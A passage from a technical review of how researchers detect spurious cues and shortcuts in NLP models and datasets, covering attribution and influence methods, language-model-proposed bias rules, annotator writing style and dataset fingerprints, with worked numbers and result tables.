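plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here a is the average pull of the unwanted signal on the weights, ‖μ‖ is the average pull of the task, and r is the number of separate directions over which the task's pull is spread. If the unwanted signal pulls ten times as hard as the task and r is 25, the error is at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means no guarantee at all. If it pulls a tenth as hard, the formula gives 4, so there is no guarantee.

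Other researchers use a large language model's own behaviour to guide the search. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model on instruction data, uses a method called causal-guided active learning (CAL) to identify biased features in the fine-tuned model, corrects the data and fine-tunes the model again. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) compares CAL with other debiasing methods on tests that combine several biases. Three large language models scored much lower on these tests than on HANS. CAL gave the best results when the prompt contained no worked examples, but scores remained poor on the test with the most biases, and even a model of about 200 billion parameters did not do well. These results are consistent with large models relying on many cues, although examples that combine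 several biases may also be harder for other reasons.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to propose cues. It reads training examples without their labels and writes short rules that a computer can check, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation. They keep the rules that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. They then use a language model to edit examples, removing each cue while preserving the meaning, and measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

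On MNLI, the search produced ten cues, including three forms of word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One cue was a pair of opposites: "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It made the odds of contradiction ten times as high, yet neither model measurably relied on it. As a check, the researchers ran the method on two sentiment datasets, where the most predictive words mostly express the sentiment itself. None of the 13 cues they could test there counted as a shortcut.

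Debiasing BERT with the discovered cues raised its accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, the largest gain of any method discussed here. However, the baseline was only 52.4%, and the final score of 65.0% is below what Utama and colleagues reached in 2020. BERT's score on HANS varies a lot between training runs and set-ups, so gains from different papers are hard to compare.

The results on toxic comments are more informative, because the relevant groups depend on which of eight identities a comment mentions. The search found six of the eight without any identity labels, while a simple ranking of predictive words found insults but none of the identities. Retraining BERT's last layer with the discovered cues raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier result with hand-labelled groups (70.1%). The cues' advantage over the word ranking depends on the debiasing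 method, though. With a product of experts, the cues gave only 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the word ranking.

The search can only find cues that can be written as a short rule, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes style, topic and other features that a model represents only internally. When they applied it to human preferences between chatbot answers, it found known biases such as length and formatting. In the part of the data that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed cues passed the statistical checks. Either that part contains no surface bias, or its biases cannot be expressed as short rules.

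## Finding candidate biases with attribution and influence scores

A weak model can flag examples that probably contain a cue, but a person still has to identify the cue. Researchers can also look for the cue in the trained full-sized model. Attribution methods score each word of an input by how much it affected the prediction, while influence methods score each training example in the same way. If a model labels a review positive because it mentions Spielberg, attribution should highlight his name, and influence should return positive training reviews of his films.

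### Attribution

A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers. Let x_i be the embedding of word i and f the model's score for a label. The gradient of f with respect to x_i measures how f responds to small changes in x_i. The simplest attribution score is the size of this gradient. Another common score, gradient times input, is the dot product of the gradient and x_i. A negative score marks the word as evidence against the label.

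When a model is already certain, small changes to the input barely affect its output, so the gradient can be close to zero even for the decisive word. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an uninformative baseline b, such as a list of zeros, and moving to the real input x in m steps:

score(i) = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇f(b + (k/m)(x − b)).

The sum runs over the m steps, and each gradient is again with respect to word i.

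SHAP removes whole words instead. A word's score is the average change in the output when the word is added, over all possible orders of adding the words. Suppose a model gives a positive label a probability of 0.5 for an empty review, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.7 for "not bad". Adding "not" changes the probability by −0.1 if it comes first and by +0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. The score for "bad" is −0.05. The two scores add up to the total change of 0.2, but they make "not" look like a word of praise, when the model has learned that it reverses "bad". A text of 20 words has over a million subsets, so SHAP usually uses a sample of them.

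These methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) used four of them to rank the words in a sentence containing the name "Eastwood" by their importance to a BERT sentiment classifier. Gradient size ranked the name first, integrated gradients ranked it in the middle, and gradient times input and LIME ranked it last. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions for copies of the sentence with random words removed. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names would not know which ranking to trust.

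To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues planted cues in three datasets. In some versions a single new word determined the label, and in others two words determined it only when they appeared together or in a certain order. The trained models scored at least 99.7% on examples that only the planted cue could solve, so the researchers knew which words mattered most. Some popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Small choices, such as whether to use probabilities or logits, could change the results considerably. A developer looking for an unknown cue doesn't know which words matter, so can't check the methods against them.

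### Influence

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The influence of a training example on a test example is

−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train),

where L is the loss and the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters.

- ∇L(train) describes how each parameter affects the loss on the training example, and so which way the example pulls the parameters.
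- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse turns the pull into an actual shift of the parameters. The shift is larger where the loss is flat, because the other examples offer less resistance.
- ∇L(test) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test example.

If a model with one parameter has a training gradient of −2, a test gradient of −1 and a curvature of 4, the influence is −0.5, so giving the training example more weight lowers the test loss. With a curvature of 0.5, the influence would be −4. The estimated effect of removing the example is the influence with its sign reversed, divided by the number of training examples. For an influence of −0.5 and 10,000 examples, the test loss would rise by only 0.00005.

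For a model the size of BERT, with 110 million parameters, H would have about 12 quadrillion entries, making it too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang therefore approximate the result using products of H with single vectors, which a computer can calculate without writing out H. The formula also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that the model has been trained to that point. Neural networks meet neither condition, so researchers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible.

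Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested whether the approximation works for BERT. They fine-tuned only its last four layers, on 10,000 film-review sentences for sentiment and 10,000 MNLI pairs for NLI. Even then, scoring the training set for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics card. For each test input, they removed a tenth of the training examples, retrained the model and measured the change in its confidence in the original prediction. The table shows averages over five random seeds.

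| Training examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% that most support the prediction | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| The 10% that most oppose it | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| The 10% with influence closest to zero | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| A random 10% | −1.7% | +0.1% |

Removing the most supportive examples had by far the largest effect, so the ranking is informative, at least for large groups of examples. The experiment did not check the estimates for individual examples.

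Han and colleagues then compared influence with attribution. For sentiment, the two mostly agreed, in that training examples containing the test input's most important word tended to be more influential. For NLI, such examples tended to be less influential, probably because the label depends on relations between words, which single-word scores cannot capture.

One of their NLI examples pairs "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly predicted entailment, but the most supportive training examples had little to do with the passive voice. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Like the test pair, these examples had word overlap between their two sentences, which suggests that BERT may have relied on the overlap to reach the right answer.

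To measure this, the researchers fitted a curve relating each training example's influence to its word overlap. A positive coefficient means overlap is higher among the most influential examples, whether they support or oppose the prediction. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for pairs from HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, and 0.00065 for ordinary MNLI pairs. Adding "not" to the hypotheses of entailed HANS pairs lowered the overlap coefficient from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and raised the negation coefficient from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

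The coefficient for overlap was almost the same whether BERT predicted entailment or non-entailment. Han and colleagues take this to mean that BERT still detected the overlap when it predicted non-entailment. But influence may partly reflect similarity, in which case the most influential training pairs for a test pair with high overlap would also have high overlap, whatever rule the model uses. Han and colleagues accept that finding a cue in the influential examples is not enough to show that the model used it.

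The estimates can also be wrong. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that they were fairly accurate for shallow image networks but often erroneous for very deep and wide ones. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) analyses a separate problem, which is that a small change to the test input alters ∇L(test) and can therefore change which training examples appear influential. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) states that the reason for the fragility remains unclear and examines the procedures researchers use to validate the estimates. The removal test succeeded for BERT with two thirds of its layers frozen, but this is little assurance for a much larger model with every layer trained.

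### Whether people can find a cue from the scores

Influential training examples can be long, and a reader has to guess what makes them influential. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) address this in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* by retrieving the training examples that matter for a prediction and highlighting the most important words in them.

They first tested the idea on a known cue, the ratings such as "8/10" that appear in some IMDb film reviews. When they changed the ratings in 100 test reviews to the opposite extreme, 38% of BERT's predictions changed. Integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for 78% of these reviews, and the best combined method did so for 99%.

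Attribution alone cannot easily reveal word overlap in HANS, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Training pairs also contain words that occur in only one of the two sentences, so it is informative when the highlighted word occurs in both. The best combined method highlighted a shared word in 81% of cases, compared with 17% expected by chance. The methods that did well retrieved training examples whose BERT representations were similar to that of the test pair. Methods that approximated influence reached only 38% to 40%.

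The method also found a problem in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. When a test question had the form "Is X the same as Y?", the influential training questions often had the same form. Rewording the test questions as "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but it changed only 23% of the predictions. This form does not predict the answer in the dataset, so searching for words that predict the label would not have found the problem.

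Pezeshkpour and colleagues then asked nine graduate students to find planted cues in film reviews. The cues were adjectives, first names or pronouns that predicted the label in the training set but not in the test set. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews for each type of cue, with a different kind of explanation for each type, and could test ideas by entering new text.

| Explanation | Planted cues identified | Average time |
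|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| Highlighted words in influential training examples | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Combining the scores helped, although nine people are too few for precise comparisons. The students still missed more than half of the cues, even though they knew that the cues were particular words, the planted link to the label was very strong, and all the test reviews could contain the cue. An unknown bias may not appear in the developer's test set, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider building a suitable set the biggest challenge for their approach.

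Biases are much harder to find when users don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier for use, and warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped people detect the problem. With the warning, only one kind helped, and only for visible signals. It measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has already specified.

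The researchers also found that attribution can highlight a tag even when the classifier ignores it. A person who looks only at images without the tag may also fail to notice that a classifier depends on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explanation methods and proposes a way to compare how well they reveal unknown cues. Both studies compare models that rely on a spurious signal with models that do not, which a developer with only one trained model cannot do.

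### Pooling attributions over a corpus

Instead of inspecting predictions one by one, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, average each word's score over a whole corpus. They mostly use attention, the weight BERT gives each word when it builds the representation it classifies, and lower the scores of rare words. This produces a list of important words, most of them legitimate. Two filters then try to remove the legitimate ones:

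1. Compare the scores for the same model on two datasets. "Great" should matter for both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films.
2. Replace each remaining word with synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, the word is probably a legitimate one specific to the domain, such as "delicious". If accuracy drops, the word is more likely to be a shortcut.

Three crowdworkers judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they considered shortcuts.

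| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The filters worked, but most of the words on the final list for films were still legitimate, not shortcuts. For kitchen products, the shortcuts included brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart. Masking the confirmed shortcuts in the training data raised accuracy from 71.5% to 72.8% when a model trained on kitchen reviews classified film reviews. It changed accuracy little in most other combinations of training and test data. Integrated gradients gave about the same precision as attention, so the filters seem to matter more than the choice between these two scores.

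Comparing datasets works only if one of them lacks the bias. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this is rarely true when the datasets share an annotation protocol, as SNLI and MNLI do. Negation would look important in both and pass as legitimate. The synonym test has a different weakness, which is that a replacement can make the sentence odd. When "keep bread I made fresh" became "keep loaf I made fresh", the prediction changed. The model may have relied on "bread", or it may have handled the odd sentence badly.

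### Proposing cues as rules

UNMASK, the method from 2026 in which a language model proposes the cues, starts from the dataset and turns to the trained model later. Its search on MNLI had five steps:

1. GPT-4o read a sample of 5,000 training examples in small batches and proposed 625 rules, each with a description and a line of code.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty rules. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 172.
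3. To pass the statistical check, a rule had to predict a label significantly, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, in two separate parts of the sample. The researchers ranked the rules that passed by how strongly and how often they predicted the label, and kept the top ten that did not largely duplicate each other.
4. They looked at examples that contain a cue but have a different label from the one it predicts. If a model still chose the predicted label unusually often, the cue went on to the final step. All ten did.
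5. GPT-4o edited the cue out of a set of examples. A program checked that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without knowing the expected answer. A cue counted as exploited if the probability of the label it predicts fell by at least three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edited examples from MNLI and a set of toxic comments had kept their label.

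The table lists the ten cues and the number of edited pairs in each test. The researchers trained three versions of each model with different random seeds, and the results were the same for all three.

| Rule | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | Both |
| More than half of the shorter sentence in common | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | Both |
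| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | BERT |
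| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | BERT |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, with negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | Neither |

Several of the listed rules are similar. Three measure word overlap, and most of the rules for contradiction involve negative words. Edits usually remove several cues at once, so the measured effect of one cue can include the effects of others. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured effect as an upper limit.

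GPT-4o's training data very probably included papers about the biases in MNLI, which makes its rediscovery of overlap and negation less impressive. Replacing it with an open-weight model gave a similar list (eight of the ten cues matched by one comparison), but that model's training data may have included the same papers. The toxic comments are a somewhat better test, since the proposals for them included frequent use of "you" and interjections, which the dataset's identity labels do not cover.

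To reduce these biases, the researchers use the same rules to sort the training data. Each cue divides MNLI into six groups, according to which of the three labels an example has and whether the cue is present, and they sample equally from all six. The version that did best on HANS combined a product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of cue and label. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 74.5% to 78.6%, a smaller gain than BERT's. Training against a cue can leave most of the problem in place, even when researchers have confirmed that the model uses that cue. After this training, BERT was right on only 19% of the non-entailed HANS pairs in which the hypothesis repeats a continuous run of words from the premise.

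### What RoBERTa's shorter list says about substitution

RoBERTa's shorter list fits the hypothesis that better models rely less on cues in general, but RoBERTa could also have replaced the three cues that only BERT exploited with others that are not on the list. The table contains no cue that only RoBERTa exploits, which is slight evidence against such substitution among strong, easily described cues. But the researchers tested only ten of the 172 distinct candidates, and selected them by how well they predict the label, without looking at either model. RoBERTa may still use cues that BERT does not, either among the other 162 or of a kind that no rule describes.

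The difference between the models is also uncertain. The three tests that RoBERTa passed used 47 to 78 pairs each. For the rule with 78 pairs, removing the cue lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points, and the reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 2.2. If RoBERTa's standard error is similar, its 95% confidence interval extends more than four points to either side of the estimate, so the test could miss an effect above the three-point threshold. The result for the cue that neither model was found to exploit is even less certain. Its average effect was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for negation, but the test had only 27 pairs.

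The experiment does not compare model sizes, because both models are the base versions. RoBERTa's advantage also does not hold for every task. On the toxic comments, RoBERTa used all ten discovered cues, with effects about as large as BERT's. Before debiasing, its accuracy on the worst group was also lower, at 55.7% compared with 59.0% for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining helps against word overlap but does not weaken the association between identity terms and toxicity.

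### Cues that leave no high score

All these methods look for cues that stand out, so they may miss weak ones. Suppose each word in a ten-word sentence adds 0.2 to the logit of one of two labels. Together they add 2, which gives the label a probability of 88%. An attribution method would assign each word a tenth of the total, so none would look suspicious. Removing one word would lower the probability by only 2.3 points, below UNMASK's threshold of three.

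Averaging over a corpus can measure a weak effect precisely, but a word like "to" would still rank far below "excellent". Researchers who use these rankings usually read only the top few dozen words. Reading further down would not help much, because almost every word has some effect and a person would have to judge thousands of words.

UNMASK also excludes weak cues at an earlier stage. With three equally common labels, an odds ratio threshold of 1.5 requires about 43% of the examples with an uncommon cue to have the predicted label. A word that raises the share from 33.3% to 35.3% has an odds ratio of only about 1.1. Lowering the threshold would admit many more rules, and each would need many more edited examples because smaller effects are harder to measure. One could test weak cues in groups, but someone would first have to decide which cues to group.

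### Preference data and features inside the model

Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first three steps on RewardBench 2, a set of preferences between chatbot answers. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 23 for the preferred answer. In the safety part, apologetic language had an odds ratio of 26. The mathematics phrase is little evidence that a solution is right, but an apology often accompanies a refusal, which may be the correct response to a dangerous request. The researchers did not test a reward model on these cues, so the results describe the data and not what a model learned from it.

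RewardExplainer, discussed earlier, starts from a reward model's choices and describes possible biases in ordinary language, so it could in principle cover tone or style as well as countable features. Methods based on sparse autoencoders start from features of the model's internal activity, so a cue does not have to fit a rule. A person or a language model still has to recognise what each feature represents.

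A model can rely on a known cue even when its internal representations of the cue and the task label are barely aligned. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained one linear classifier to read the task label from a model's internal representation and another to read the cue, then measured how closely their directions align on a scale from 0 to 1. Singh interprets low alignment as a sign that a cue is less likely to drive predictions. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the alignment was 0.28 for a planted capitalisation cue and 0.007 for a planted speaker label. But when the speaker label was present in 99% of the training examples, the model scored about 30 points lower on test examples without it than on those with it, so it clearly relied on the label.

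## Annotator identity and writing style as hidden cues

Attribution scores and searches for rules can easily miss writing style, because it is hard to express as a short rule or to spot in a ranking of words. A model can recognise a particular crowdworker from many small signs at once, even if a reader cannot describe how that person writes. If the person's habits are linked to the labels, recognising the person helps the model predict the labels.

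### How the writer can predict the label

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) point out in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that dataset builders often have a small group of good crowdworkers write many examples each. The more questions one person writes, the more chances a model has to learn that person's habits. If the person tends to make the correct option the longest, the model can pick the longest option whenever it recognises their style.

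A writer's identity can help a model interpret other cues even when it doesn't predict the label by itself. Each MNLI writer produced one hypothesis per label for every premise, so every writer's labels are close to balanced. But suppose writer A makes entailed hypotheses short and neutral ones long, while writer B does the opposite. If both write the same number of hypotheses, length has no relation to the label in the combined data, and a statistical test for length would find nothing. A model that can distinguish the writers by their punctuation can still use length to separate the two labels perfectly.

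### Three datasets with known writers

Geva and colleagues studied MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (on scientific facts) and CommonsenseQA. All three datasets record who wrote each example. The table gives the main results for BERT.

| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share from the five most productive writers | 22% | 53% | 70% |
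| Accuracy without the writer's identifier | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the identifier | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| F1 for recognising productive writers | Below 0.5 | 0.8 for the top writer | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Change in accuracy on five groups of new writers (points) | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

The researchers started each input with a code identifying its writer. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could well be due to chance (p = 0.12).

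They then trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone, choosing among the five most productive writers and "other". BERT's F1 score was high for the CommonsenseQA writers and much lower for the MNLI writers. F1 combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. This experiment shows that the text reveals who wrote it, but not that a model trained on the actual task uses that information.

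To test that, the researchers built test sets from examples by people who had written none of the training data, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. Each dataset had five such test sets, each drawn from five less productive writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell sharply for every group. On MNLI, the changes were small and went in both directions. The CommonsenseQA groups contained only about 40 to 100 questions each, and the results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence.

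A low score on new writers could also mean that those people write difficult questions. To test this, the researchers took one productive writer at a time, kept that person's examples for testing, and then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were just difficult, a few more of them in training should not help much. For both question datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers. Some of this gain may come from a writer's preferred topics rather than style, but either way the model was learning about the writer.

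On MNLI, the added examples made almost no difference, and Geva and colleagues conclude that its writers differ mostly in how difficult their examples are. Yet the identifier improved accuracy on MNLI by 1.6 points, a highly significant gain. One explanation is that MNLI writers do have useful habits, but BERT cannot recognise the writers well enough to exploit them. A model better at recognising style might exploit those habits.

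### Why a random split hides the bias

A random split usually puts examples by the same people in both the training and test sets. The most productive OpenBookQA writer wrote 24% of the questions, or about 1,310. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the dataset for testing, about 260 of this person's questions will be in the test set and 1,050 in the training set. A model can then raise its test score by learning this person's habits, and the developer cannot tell whether the higher score comes from those habits or from a better understanding of science.

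Geva and colleagues recommend annotator-disjoint splits, in which no annotator contributes to both the training and test sets. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) follows a similar practice for online posts, keeping each user's posts in a single split so that a model cannot benefit from recognising a user it has seen before.

Models do not always gain much from recognising authors. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports an F1 of 89.3% for detecting anxiety in posts by new authors, and about 90% with a random split. A developer therefore cannot infer the size of the gain from a model's ability to recognise authors.

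### Habits that come from the task

An annotator-disjoint split only detects habits that differ between people. If everyone responds to the same task in the same way, the writers in the test set will have the same habits as those in the training set.

*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) found that writing style was a hidden cue in the story cloze task, where a model reads four sentences of a story and chooses between a right and a wrong ending. The same person wrote both endings of each pair, so that differences between authors could not reveal the answer. The dataset's creators also tried nine simple baselines, all of which scored close to chance.

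Schwartz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the endings without the stories. It used the length of the ending, short sequences of words in which tags such as "noun" replaced the content words, and sequences of four characters. The classifier identified single endings as right or wrong with 64.5% accuracy. When it compared the two endings of a pair, it reached 72.4%, only 2.3 points below the best system at the time.

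The differences were slight. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Right endings used more pronouns and "and" more often, while wrong ones more often began with a name and used negative words such as "hates". Some of these differences concern content more than style, and a four-character sequence can capture part of a content word. But the same person wrote both endings, so being asked for a wrong ending must have changed how people wrote.

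Better instructions may reduce this effect. Writers for COPA, another test of common sense, received instructions to be brief and to avoid names and slang. The story classifier scored 53.2% on COPA, close to chance. But COPA has only 1,000 examples, which may explain part of the difference.

### Habits that come from the instructions

Instructions usually contain a few examples, and writers tend to imitate them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) identified the most common word pattern in the instructions for each of 14 datasets. On average, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions and about 60% of the examples that crowdworkers then wrote followed that pattern. In one set of questions about event duration, every example in the instructions began with "How long", and 87.6% of the collected questions used the same wording. The patterns became much less common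 when the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples.

They also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern and tested them on questions that did not. Across the six datasets on which they tested two sizes of T5, the smaller model scored an average of 8.6 points lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger model 4.4 points lower. This fits the finding that larger models generally depend less on cues that researchers can name, but it doesn't show what larger models use instead.

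These patterns are also not shortcuts in the strict sense, because they don't reveal the answer. A question that begins "How many field goals" doesn't contain the number of field goals, but a model trained mostly on such questions gets little practice with other types.

Instructions can tie particular words to a label when they include a separate example for each label, as the SNLI instructions do. Proebsting and Poliak found this when they gave those instructions to language models. In Llama 2's hypotheses, "Someone" appeared 4,092 times at the start of a sentence or phrase, always with the neutral label. Hypotheses containing "catch" were labeled neutral 95% of the time. Both words come from the neutral example in the prompt.

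### When more writers help

As Gardner and colleagues argue, more writers help only if their biases are uncorrelated. Even then, unequal contributions reduce the benefit. Suppose each writer's use of a word leans towards one label by 10 percentage points, in a random direction. If CommonsenseQA's 132 writers were equally productive, the typical lean in the whole dataset would be 10/√132, or about 0.9 points. When contributions are unequal, the typical lean is 10 times the square root of the sum of the writers' squared shares of the dataset. The five most productive CommonsenseQA writers alone bring this to about 3.2 points, so the 132 writers reduce the lean no more than ten equally productive writers would.

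Dataset builders can make shared biases less likely by varying the conditions in which people write. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each writer a different random sample of examples from a growing pool. Gardner and colleagues suggest using images as prompts, or giving writers random words to include. They also suggest collecting the test data by a different process from the training data, which would expose some habits that an annotator-disjoint split misses.

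### Language models as writers

A single language model that writes a whole dataset resembles a crowdworker who writes every example. In the NLI data that Proebsting and Poliak collected from three language models, a basic classifier using only the ten most informative words predicted the label with over 60% accuracy on each model's data. On SNLI, it barely beat guessing the most common label.

Some words that were weak cues to the label in human-written hypotheses were strong cues in hypotheses written by GPT-4. In SNLI, "to" and "for" are only slightly associated with the neutral label. In GPT-4's hypotheses, 85% of the 7,087 occurrences of "to" and 89% of the 5,791 occurrences of "for" were in examples labelled neutral.

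Combining text from several models may help less than combining text from several people, because models write in similar ways. The hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's text worked much better on other models' text than on SNLI. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) likewise found that language models write similar wrong answers for multiple-choice questions, and that these mostly differ from the ones people write.

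Proebsting and Poliak used one prompt and did not filter the results, so a more careful process could produce better data. They also did not test whether models that see both sentences rely on these cues.

Two language models that saw only the hypotheses in *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reached an F1 of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. This suggests that the dataset is free of such cues, but the evidence is weak unless the models could first learn the cues from labelled examples. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a model that saw only the answer options of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, scored 23% before fine-tuning and 41% after.

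### Recognising the source of a text

Classifiers can also tell apart collections of text that no single person or model wrote. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compares large collections of web pages used for pretraining. Two of these, C4 and FineWeb, come from the same public archive, Common Crawl, and their builders removed duplicates and low-quality pages in similar ways. A 160-million-parameter classifier identified which of the two a text came from with 88% accuracy. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on 320 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the researchers had looked at only a few texts from each collection.

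The difference has no single source. The researchers changed the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier each time:

| Version of the texts | Accuracy, C4 or FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence by GPT-4o-mini | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Original words without line breaks, lists and similar formatting | 72.4% |
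| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting matters most, but the collections also differ in vocabulary and content. The source remains recognisable after an edit removes any one of these properties, as one would expect if the cue combines many weaker ones.

These traces also appear in the text that trained models generate. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three language models, each pretrained on a different web collection. A classifier trained only on the original collections matched 89.2% of the generated texts to the collection their model was pretrained on, close to its 89.8% accuracy on text from the collections themselves.

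Chat models are recognisable too. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify with high accuracy which model had written a response, and that shuffling the words barely reduced that accuracy. In Mansour and Heckel's tests, the hardest pair to tell apart was GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On one set of prompts, the small classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time, which is close to chance, while a classifier built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was wrong 30% of the time. The two classifiers differ in design as well as size, but the result shows that a stronger classifier can partly distinguish sources that a weaker one cannot.

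The similarity between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 may mean that DeepSeek-V3's developers fine-tuned it on GPT-4o's answers. Mansour and Heckel showed that this would have such an effect by fine-tuning a Qwen model on 30,000 of them. Accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. (In subliminal learning, a model acquires traits from another model's text even though the text doesn't mention them.)

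### When the source predicts the label

A recognisable source becomes a shortcut only if it is linked to the label and a model uses that link. C4 and FineWeb have no task labels, so recognising which one a text came from doesn't help a model answer anything.

In MMLU-Pro, writing style may reveal which options are wrong. Its builders took questions from an earlier test, MMLU, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, raising the total from four to ten. If a model can recognise GPT-4 Turbo's writing, it can rule out those options without reading the question. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to choose from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. The two scores are close, as they would be if the model could discard all the added options and then do as well as on MMLU. However, the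 questions in the two tests are not identical, and the researchers did not check how the model chose.

Differences in who wrote the options cannot explain every such result. In a version of MMLU for which a language model wrote the questions and all the options, right and wrong, the same method scored 61%. Similarly, one person wrote both versions of the story endings, and the task made them different. Filtering does not reliably remove these shortcuts. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce them, yet the score without the questions was higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). Chandak and colleagues note that a model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one.

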